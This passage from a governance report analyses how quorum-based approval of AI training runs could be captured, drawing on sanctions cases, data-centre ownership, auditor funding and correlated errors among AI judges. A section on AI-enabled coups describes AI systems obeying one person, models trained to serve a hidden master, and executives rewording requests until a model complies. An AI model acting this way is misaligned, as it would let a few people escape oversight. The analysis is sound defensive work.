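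Accountability doesn't restore the lost vote, however. A quorum protects against a controller who turns out to be corrupt, reckless or under threat, and an elected controller who directs three operators is still one controller. Elections are also slow and depend on what voters know. If A's executive secretly forced through a dangerous training run, the next election might be three years away, and voters could punish the decision only if they found out about it. Accountability also weakens once a government has taken over the courts, the electoral authorities or most of the press, because voters then have less chance of removing it.

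A country can keep much of both democratic control and regulatory independence by letting elected politicians write the safety rules while protecting the officials who apply them to particular cases from political pressure. For federal agencies with executive power, Trump v. Slaughter has ruled out the most direct way to protect those officials.

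## What national borders protect against

Trump v. Slaughter let one president dismiss the heads of several American agencies, but it gave him no power over an agency in Canada or Japan. Political consolidation usually stops at the border, because whoever wins an election can fill posts and pass laws in only one country. Placing operators under different governments, or jurisdictional diversity, is therefore the most obvious way to keep one government from controlling a quorum.

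A second jurisdiction makes an attack harder in several ways. A judge in country A can order an operator there to approve a training run, but an operator in country B can ignore the order until a court or ministry in B agrees to enforce it. A's police can't enter a building in B. Asking B for help takes time and reveals to another government what A is trying to do. A review group that President Obama appointed found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence.

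B also has its own voters and election dates. Polish voters removed Law and Justice in October 2023, two and a half years before Hungarian voters removed Orbán. A quorum with operators in both countries would have benefited from that gap. But for the eight years before 2023, both governments were weakening independent institutions. Countries whose politics move together therefore give a quorum less protection than the same number of politically independent countries would.

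### One operator in four places

An operator's place of incorporation, machines, parent company and staff can all be in different countries, and each gives a government a different kind of power. The country of incorporation can withdraw the operator's licence or put an administrator in charge. The country where the machines are located can seize them. The parent company's country can order the parent to instruct its subsidiary, and the country where the staff live can arrest them. Fantom sued Multichain in Singapore, for example, but the service broke down because police in China had detained its chief executive.

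The location of the machines mattered most in an earlier dispute over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a centre in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from that centre. Newspapers made this public in 2006. SWIFT later built a centre in Switzerland and stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks.

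*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. Someone counting the countries behind a quorum needs to consider both. The safest approach is to list each operator under every government that could stop or direct it. In the seven-operator example, suppose that the company in country B has a parent in country A, and that country C's operator keeps its machines in country A. The government of A can then reach five operators instead of three, and five are enough to approve a run.

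### How orders cross borders

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US investigators a customer's e-mails because they were on a server in Dublin. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The act lets a provider challenge an order that would break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States, and few have. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, but said this had never happened.

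The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data, so it could help a government read an operator's confidential safety reports, but it does not let anyone make a foreign server sign an approval. Ownership gives wider powers. A parent company can usually dismiss the directors of its foreign subsidiary, and a government that controls the parent can use that power without help from the subsidiary's country. Crypto AG, for example, was based in Switzerland, but this did not protect its customers from its American and German owners.

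Sanctions can disable an operator that has no parent abroad. Once the US Treasury puts a person or organisation on its main sanctions list, Americans and American companies generally may not do business with them, and foreign companies can be penalised for helping them. The sanctions reach further because banks settle most international dollar payments through accounts in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in New York and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

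### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT shows how an operator behaves when two jurisdictions agree and when they don't. In March 2012 the European Union barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU's own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about thirty of them. US senators had backed penalties against SWIFT the month before, so American pressure probably played a part. But the binding order came from the EU, whose law SWIFT has to follow as a Belgian company. Most of the banks were reconnected in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

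In 2018 President Trump left that agreement and announced that US sanctions would return. The EU stayed in the agreement, and in August it extended its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. The US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions if it kept serving the banks on the American list. On 5 November, the day the sanctions took full effect, SWIFT announced it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. It did not mention the US sanctions, perhaps because admitting that it was complying could have put it in breach of the blocking statute.

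SWIFT had the same legal home in 2018 as in 2012, but in 2018 its own authorities wanted it to refuse the United States. It gave in because American sanctions could have cut it off from American banks, while the penalties for breaking the blocking statute were much milder. By the counterfactual test, SWIFT could not have refused without unbearable harm.

Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its contracts with an Iranian bank in 2018, when the group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The European Court of Justice held in 2021 that the EU's blocking statute could invalidate such a termination, but that a court must also consider whether obeying the statute would cause the company disproportionate losses. A law that forbids operators to obey a foreign government therefore protects them only to the extent that their own government can make up their losses.

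### The prosecutor's e-mail account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its more than 120 member states. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

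Microsoft, by contrast, said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. So Khan apparently did lose the account, and the dispute is about who disconnected him. If the court did it to keep Microsoft's other services, the sanctions worked without Microsoft having to refuse service.

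The court has since switched to openDesk, a German alternative to Microsoft's office programs, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). A Dutch news agency report in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) describes the switch as preparation for further sanctions. However, Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* reports a claim by a defence lawyer at the court that Microsoft ended the relationship. The Dutch account is more plausible, since the press had already reported in October 2025 that the court planned to switch.

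Changing software does not stop banks and other suppliers from cutting off service. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided the court with cloud services and secure e-mail, gave up its contracts, and CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) attributes such departures to fear of American sanctions. Neither the Netherlands nor Canada had sanctioned the court.

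On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court as a whole. According to Cybernews, American companies and banks will have to stop dealing with it after 180 days if it has not met US demands. Temporary licences allow many ordinary payments until April 2027, and one covers e-mail, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, thinks that licence is meant to avoid strengthening Europe's case for doing without American technology. If he is right, European customers have some bargaining power because they could leave.

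Benjamin Thorne, the scholar interviewed in Anderson (2026), *US sanctions*, suggests that the American government may see the court as an "institutional pilot". The international body in the seven-operator example could face the same treatment. It would not answer to a parent company or any single national government, but it would still need a bank and an internet connection, and its staff would still need credit cards.

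### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

A system with participants all over the world can still depend on a few companies that one country can reach. Hundreds of thousands of validators run Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Every 12 seconds, the network selects one validator to add a block of transactions. Since September 2022, most validators have taken ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays.

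Some hoped this arrangement would resist government pressure. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) explains that a validator signs a block without seeing its contents, so nobody can reasonably expect the validator to filter out transactions. But builders and relays do see the contents, and there are far fewer builders and relays than validators.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its core programs run on Ethereum, and nobody can switch them off. Some relays responded by promising to reject blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. One of the relays that filtered them out, run by the company Flashbots, carried nearly 80% of Ethereum blocks, according to *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022).

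At first, relays that promised to comply with the sanctions handled more than 80% of the blocks from outside builders, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*. The tracking site MEV Watch put their share of daily blocks at 79% in late November 2022 and 47% in mid-February 2023, after many validators had added relays that did not filter. These figures reflect the relays' stated policies more than their actual filtering, since every relay that claimed to comply let some forbidden transactions through, though far fewer than the others did. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) attributed 46% of the blocks in its sample to participants who intended to comply.

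The filtering delayed transactions but could not stop them, because a transaction needs only one willing block producer. If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is 1/0.21, or about 4.8 blocks, just under a minute. At 47%, the average wait is 23 seconds. An approval under the five-of-seven rule is much easier to block because it needs five willing operators at once.

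A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can own or change are not property that it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) measured deposits, withdrawals and new users on three networks from January 2020 to June 2025. Activity collapsed after the sanctions, with the pools for large sums emptying first, and did not recover after the reversal. The data cover only about three months after the reversal, which is a short time for a recovery, and prosecutions of the developers may also have deterred people. A Dutch court had sentenced one of them to prison in 2024, so the second jurisdiction added to the pressure.

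### Who operates the world's data centres

Many governments want data centres on their own territory to keep them out of foreign governments' control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined whether building locally achieves this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, then checked the original sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data collection ending in the third quarter of 2024. They recorded who operated each project, either by running the site or by providing cloud services there. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a rough substitute.

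| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (neither US nor Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | under 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for nearly half of the investment. A country can therefore have many local data centres and still depend on foreign operators for most of its computing power. The researchers conclude that building locally does not guarantee control.

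The biggest uncertainty is the 36% of investment with no known operator. Even if domestic companies run all of it, American companies would operate 48% of the total. If the unknown operators resemble the known ones, the American share is about 75%. China probably discloses less about its data centres than other countries, which would make the American share look too large. The researchers call their data a sample rather than a census.

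Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government might reach. About 54% is in the United States. Adding 48% of the rest gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or roughly 76%. The United States could claim jurisdiction over this share, but they point out that a claim does not amount to control. The host government can make its own claim, and its police are closer to the machines. For operators that monitor AI training, though, two governments with power over one data centre may be worse than one, because an attacker can choose whichever is easier to capture.

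### Root servers and Tor

Two systems that have worked for decades spread their operators across countries, but their designers had different threats in mind. One is the internet's root servers, which hold the top level of its directory of names. Twelve organisations run them under thirteen addresses. Nine are American, including three federal bodies, and Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan have one each. Together they run well over a thousand machines around the world.

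Dividing the internet's root name servers among separate operators protects mainly against breakdowns and overload. Every operator publishes the same root zone file, so a computer needs an answer from only one of them. In October 2002 attackers flooded all thirteen server addresses with traffic for about an hour, and most users noticed nothing. The arrangement gives less protection against a false entry in the file, because the operators do not vote on its contents. ICANN and Verisign, both American organizations, prepare it.

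The operators can in principle take their copy from somewhere else. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who then managed the directory, e-mailed eight of them to ask that they use his machine as their source instead of the official one. The eight were separate organisations, but they all trusted his judgement and made the change. A US government official soon made him reverse it.

The US government later cut its formal ties with ICANN. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) cite ICANN as evidence that such self-organised governance can last. They argue that a network of many bodies would handle AI better than one central authority because it can survive failures at any single point. This is a good argument about failures, but it applies less to deliberate capture, since ICANN remains a Californian non-profit that US courts and sanctions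 can reach.

Tor hides which websites people visit by passing their traffic through computers that volunteers run. Someone who controlled the list of these computers could send users through machines that spy on them. To guard against such capture, nine directory authorities vote on the list every hour, and a user's software accepts it only if a majority of at least five have signed. Four of the authorities' operators are based in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden.

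Forcing through a false list takes signatures from five authorities, and blocking a genuine one takes five refusals. No country has that many authorities. The US government would have to win over at least one elsewhere. But the five European authorities are all in the EU, whose members have agreed to carry out each other's arrest warrants with few checks. A joint European operation might therefore reach a majority through four police forces that are used to working together.

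In January 2010 intruders broke into two of Tor's then seven directory authorities, one in the United States and one in Germany. They apparently did not realise what the machines were for. The border between the two countries did nothing to stop them, because hackers do not need a local court's permission. Users were protected because an attacker needed signatures from four authorities.

### Chips that answer to several governments

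Some researchers want governments to approve what AI chips may do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each chip inside a tamper-proof casing. This processor would check the chip's work against rules, which might forbid training a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several governments could control those rules. The manufacturer builds the governments' public keys into the chip, which then accepts a change only if every government has signed it. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, so nobody can keep using an old version. If the governments cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current rules. Without either, the chip stops working or falls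 back to a restrictive minimum.

Requiring every government to sign makes it hard for one government to impose rules that serve its own interests, but it also lets the government least worried about a danger veto any new restriction. A veto in the seven-operator example stops the training run, whereas a veto here lets the run go ahead if the existing rules already allow it. A government that secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could use its veto to keep everyone else bound by them.

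A k-of-n rule would remove the single veto. Aarne and Petrie warn that the other governments could then combine against a country, for example by slowing down the type of chip it uses most, so they expect major powers to insist on a veto. If an extension requires too few signatures, some governments could also publicly adopt stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre.

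Nobody has yet implemented a detailed design, and Ansari lists basic open questions, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not answer. Political agreement is also difficult. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its own AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models. Verifying compliance without revealing the models might ease China's objection, but it would not give the United States a reason to join.

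### Adding governments that nobody trusts

The main objection to jurisdictional diversity is that it brings in worse governments. Replacing an operator in country A with one in a country where judges take orders from the president spreads the group across more countries but leaves it with one fewer reliable member. Even a well-run government may vote for its own advantage. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use AI rules to promote their national interests while companies try to capture the rules for themselves.

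The usual reply is that a quorum needs members who distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to hardware. In their design, two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, and other countries only have to believe that the two blocs will not collude.

The seven-operator example can test the reply under the harsh assumption that every government controls all the operators on its territory. Suppose an operator in country D, which nobody trusts, replaces the university in country A.

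| Membership | Captures to force an approval | Captures to block one |
|---|---|---|
| A has three, B two, C one, international body one | 2 | 1 |
| A has two, B two, C one, D one, international body one | 3 | 2 |
| The same, but D is itself the attacker | 2 more | 1 more |

Adding D makes both attacks harder for anyone else. If D is the attacker, it must capture two more controllers to force an approval, as many as any attacker needed before the change. Blocking becomes slightly easier for D, because capturing either A or B is now enough, whereas before only capturing A would have worked. The reply is therefore right about forced approvals, as long as an untrusted government gets only one vote.

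The protection that national borders offer depends on rival governments wanting different outcomes. Two hostile governments may each want to approve a dangerous run of their own and trade votes to do it. In November 2003, France and Germany both faced EU penalties for excessive budget deficits, and the EU's finance ministers, including their own, suspended the procedure against both. A rule that bars governments from voting on runs in their own country would not prevent such a trade, since each could still vote for the other's run.

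Mutual distrust also doesn't protect secrets. If all seven operators receive a developer's full safety report, D can read the report as soon as D joins, even if the other six distrust it. The group could give D's operator only a summary, but then D would vote on a run it could not properly check.

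## What different kinds of institution add

A group of operators that wants to keep a developer's safety report from foreign parties has to find independent members in its own country. Six auditing companies would compete for the same contracts and be subject to the same company law, so one measure could put pressure on all of them. A company, a public agency, a court, a university, a charity and the local office of an international body have less in common, because they have different sources of funding, legal duties and professional norms, and different people appoint their leaders.

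The table rates how exposed each kind of institution is to government pressure to sign something it should refuse. The ratings are rough judgements and assume a democracy whose courts still work.

| Kind | Orders | Money | Appointments | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Medium: a statute can compel it, but it can sue | High: it can lose contracts and investors | Low: shareholders choose the board | High: customers can leave |
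| Public agency | High: it usually belongs to the executive | High: ministers propose its budget each year | High: the government usually picks its head | Low: it has no customers to lose |
| Court | Low: nobody may tell a judge how to rule | Low: the law often forbids cutting judges' pay | Medium: politicians choose new judges but can rarely remove sitting ones | Medium: people must respect its rulings for them to work |
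| University | Low: academic freedom limits orders about research | High: it needs grants | Medium: governments appoint many public universities' boards | High: it needs students and scholars |
| Charity | Low: few laws let officials direct its work | Medium: it can lose tax benefits and nervous donors | Low: trustees usually choose their successors | High: donors rely on its good name |
| International body | Low: a treaty often gives it immunity | Medium: a large member can withhold its dues | Low: member states choose its head together | Medium: it needs the trust of other members |

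At most three of the six institutions are highly exposed to any one pressure, whereas six companies would all be highly exposed to losing money and customers. Under the five-of-seven rule, a measure that sways three operators can block an approval but cannot force one.

Legal duties and professional norms determine who will object if an operator gives in to pressure. A judge has to publish reasons, which a higher court can reject. An academic who signs a false report risks her standing with colleagues abroad, whom her government can't easily influence. A company's directors, by contrast, can often defend giving in as good for business.

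A determined government can still combine several tools. Besides dismissing inspectors general and pressuring law firms, the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard in 2025. Columbia University agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle its dispute with the administration, while Harvard sued and won in a district court. Institutional diversity made this campaign slower and more public, because each measure needed its own legal basis and could go before a different judge. This advantage shrinks when one party controls the ministries, the budget and the choice of judges.

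Diversity can also bring in members who are hard to capture but easy to mislead. A judge probably can't tell whether a developer's safety tests were any good, so the court would depend on experts from one of the other institutions. If the court and the university rely on the same expert, an attacker may only need to win over that person.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI auditing has less variety than the table might suggest. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, private evaluation organisations are typically non-profits, and together with government institutes they probably have only a few hundred staff working on the most advanced AI. The private organisations are funded mainly by philanthropy and AI companies. Developers mostly take part in audits voluntarily, so an auditor that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the next model.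 A charity, a company and a university laboratory would all face this pressure, even if they were funded differently.

Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors are more lenient when the audited party chooses or pays them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. In a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the factories they inspected. The trial also assigned those auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the source of payment may not explain the whole improvement.

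Raji and colleagues also compared thirteen audit schemes, covering products from toys to medical devices. The audited party chose and paid the auditors in all nine schemes that used private auditors, and the regulator did so in all four that used public ones. So in these schemes, private auditors depended on the industry and public auditors depended on the government. Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose private auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

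Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but they doubt this is enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They also want audit firms not to depend heavily on one client. The usual benchmark in other fields is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which may be too strict in an industry with so few clients. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as alternative sources of payment, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

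Paying auditors from a central fund would make them financially independent of the companies they examine, but whoever ran the fund could stop paying all of them at once. The danger would be smaller if the law fixed the fees and a lottery assigned the auditors, since the fund's manager would then have little discretion to abuse. A lottery would also hinder an attacker who had captured one of seven auditors, because that auditor would have only a one-in-seven chance of getting a particular case. Another option is to pay some auditors from a levy and others through insurers, so that no single payer can pressure them all.

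Auditors may also own shares in the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the developer and should disclose indirect ones, such as those held through an investment fund or another company. Amazon and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so an auditor with shares in Amazon or Nvidia has an indirect stake in two competing developers. Disclosure seems enough for a small holding in a broad fund, since one unfavorable audit would hardly change its value. The conflict is more serious for an auditor who used to work for a developer and has most of her savings in its shares, which she may be unable to sell quickly if the developer is not publicly traded.

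Both papers also propose a board to oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues would let the board revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several governments would appoint and remove its members, and its funding would come from several sources, to keep one government from capturing it.

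The PCAOB itself has no such protection, because a single federal commission appoints all five members. In June 2021, less than five months after a change of president, that commission removed the chairman and invited candidates for every seat. If an AI board worked the same way, whoever controlled the appointing commission could threaten every auditor's accreditation.

### Private regulators under one licensing body

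Hadfield's competing private regulators would also depend on one government for their licences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a voluntary version in which a government commission would issue the licences. A developer that joined would pick a regulator to audit it once a year. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

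A developer needs a certificate from only one of several competing regulators, so the regulators do not form a quorum. Adding regulators therefore makes a false certificate easier to get. If five regulators each have an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%.

Ball tries to prevent this by making a regulator's clients share its punishment. If the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer using that regulator loses its legal protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid lax regulators. This should work if companies can tell which regulators are lax and the commission is honest.

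The commission is also the obvious target for an attacker. Ball would have it judge applicants only on technical ability, let it revoke licences only for negligence or misconduct, and deny it broad rulemaking power. Its members would include the heads of technical agencies and people appointed by the president and Congress. But the agency heads already work for the president. Since Trump v. Slaughter, the president could probably dismiss the other members too, because licensing looks like executive power. The Supreme Court also held in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce federal law. A federal commission would therefore probably count as one controller, however many members it had.

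Sharing a licensing commission doesn't make private regulators less independent of anyone else. A regulator could still refuse demands from a developer, a donor or a foreign government. It might even defy the commission if its licence couldn't be revoked until a court approved. A regulator with large clients would have rich allies in court, because those clients would lose their protection if it lost its licence.

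However, a captured commission could, without threatening anyone, license an obedient new regulator and send favoured developers there for their certificates. To prevent this, the law could require certificates from two regulators, each licensed by a different government.

California has adopted a weaker version. Under a law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The agency can also suspend or remove them, on grounds that include conduct that "reasonably calls into question" their integrity, objectivity or competence, and a hostile official could stretch that wording. The audited company may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

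Across the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813*, the licensing power moved from the attorney general to a new commission and then to the agency. Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, but the governor appoints the agency's head, so the two changes removed a possible source of independence. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed the removal of the commission.

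For now the agency has little power to misuse, because no developer has to hire one of these organisations and an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. But from 2029 anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must also register with the agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor also told the agency to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether to place verifiers inside AI companies and create a government-verified "kill switch" for advanced models. If verifiers gained that access, the power to choose them would be much more useful to an attacker.

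### The people inside an operator

So far each operator has counted as a single unit, but a captured director still needs other people. Analysts have to write the false report, a lawyer has to accept it, and a technician may have to sign the approval. Any of them can refuse, delay the work or tell a journalist.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The department's third-ranking official carried out the order, but the two refusals helped cause such an outcry that Nixon accepted a replacement prosecutor within two weeks.

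Suppose each person whose help an attacker needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan. With three people, the chance that nobody objects is 73%. With ten it is 35%, and with fifty about 0.5%. Real staff are less independent, because they watch each other and share a fear of losing their jobs. A director can also keep the plan from anyone likely to object. In Hungary's state-linked newsrooms, many journalists seem to have complied until Orbán lost power. Even so, an operator that needs many people to produce its verdicts is usually harder to capture than one that needs only three.

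### When AI replaces the staff

AI could remove this protection without changing the operator's owner, budget or legal form. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits what a leader can do. Sufficiently capable AI could replace these people and obey a single person. Leaders would have ordinary reasons to want such systems, which would work cheaply and without argument. In a crisis, a government might deploy them without proper checks.

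The paper is mainly about seizing a state, and it assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. An auditor might lose its internal check sooner, because reading, testing and writing can be automated without robots. If AI did that work under three executives, anyone who captured those three would control the auditor. Five such operators could approve a dangerous training run with the cooperation of fifteen people, when the same decision might once have needed hundreds. The differences between institutions would also shrink, because academic norms or a civil servant's duties would bind only the few people left at the top.

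The main reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought itself recommends this, along with testing by several independent groups and regular reviews of how people use the systems. A well-trained model might even refuse more reliably than staff who fear losing their pensions.

A false approval may not be clearly illegal, and officials can disagree about what the law requires. An executive could also reword a request until the model complied. An employee who refuses an order remembers it and can report it, but a model's refusal may leave only a log entry, which helps only if someone outside the executive's control reads it.

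Everything also depends on who trains the model. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want an AI system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. An executive who can retrain the model, or replace it with another, can remove a refusal that gets in the way. (Someone could also train a model to serve a hidden master, which makes the problem worse.)

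An outside supplier can make such changes harder. Forethought points out that a government cannot alter a supplier's terms of service on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War supports this, but also shows that a government can change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, which gives American suppliers a reason to train fewer refusals into their models.

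An operator that buys its AI from outside is better protected against its own executives, but it then depends on the supplier. If the operator is an auditor, that supplier may be the developer whose safety report it has to judge.

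## What shared models, chips and clouds do to independence

Even when nobody controls them all, operators with different owners in different countries can make the same mistake because they use similar AI models, or stop working on the same day because they rent from the same cloud company. These shared dependencies are harder to notice than the conflict of interest of an auditor that uses a developer's own model to judge that developer. Software engineers measured the problem of shared mistakes forty years ago.

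### Twenty-seven programs with common faults

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

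Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

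The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, a program could check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one programmer forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program. They said voting might still help, though less than it would if failures were independent. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the joint failures.

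Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Programs written by randomly chosen programmers fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the chance that two programs fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that share across inputs.

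When operators tend to miss the same dangerous training runs, a developer can be much more likely to get one approved without capturing any operator. Suppose each of the seven operators in the example misses 10% of dangerous runs. If all runs are equally hard to judge, five or more operators miss the same run about 0.018% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the runs are so hard that each operator misses them half the time, and that nobody misses the rest. Each operator still misses 10% overall, but five or more now miss the same run 4.5% of the time, about 250 times as often.

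### Nine AI judges worth two

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models, and combine several judges hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, made by companies in the United States, France and China. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most often chosen by 100 people counted as correct.

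All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% by majority vote, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. Ambiguous sentences may explain some of these errors, but on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

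The effective number was 2.18 on the full set and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. The ρ of about 0.44 mentioned earlier comes from this panel, since 9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2 gives ρ = 3.5 / 8. The example with hard training runs happens to have the same correlation, and its seven operators have an effective number of 1.9.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same family than between two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93.

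Newer models do not seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, on 400 RewardBench pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation estimate is imprecise because the models made few errors, and its plausible range is 0.42 to 0.68.

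A more independent panel of models is not always more accurate. Adding five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5% by majority vote, less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok scored without the other eight. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

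### How often different models make the same error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One possible explanation is that better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the questions were for small models, the correlation among leading models on RewardBench barely changed. That adjustment could miss difficulty that shows up only in the leading models' errors.

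These shared errors are a particular problem for an auditor that uses AI. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The bias was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

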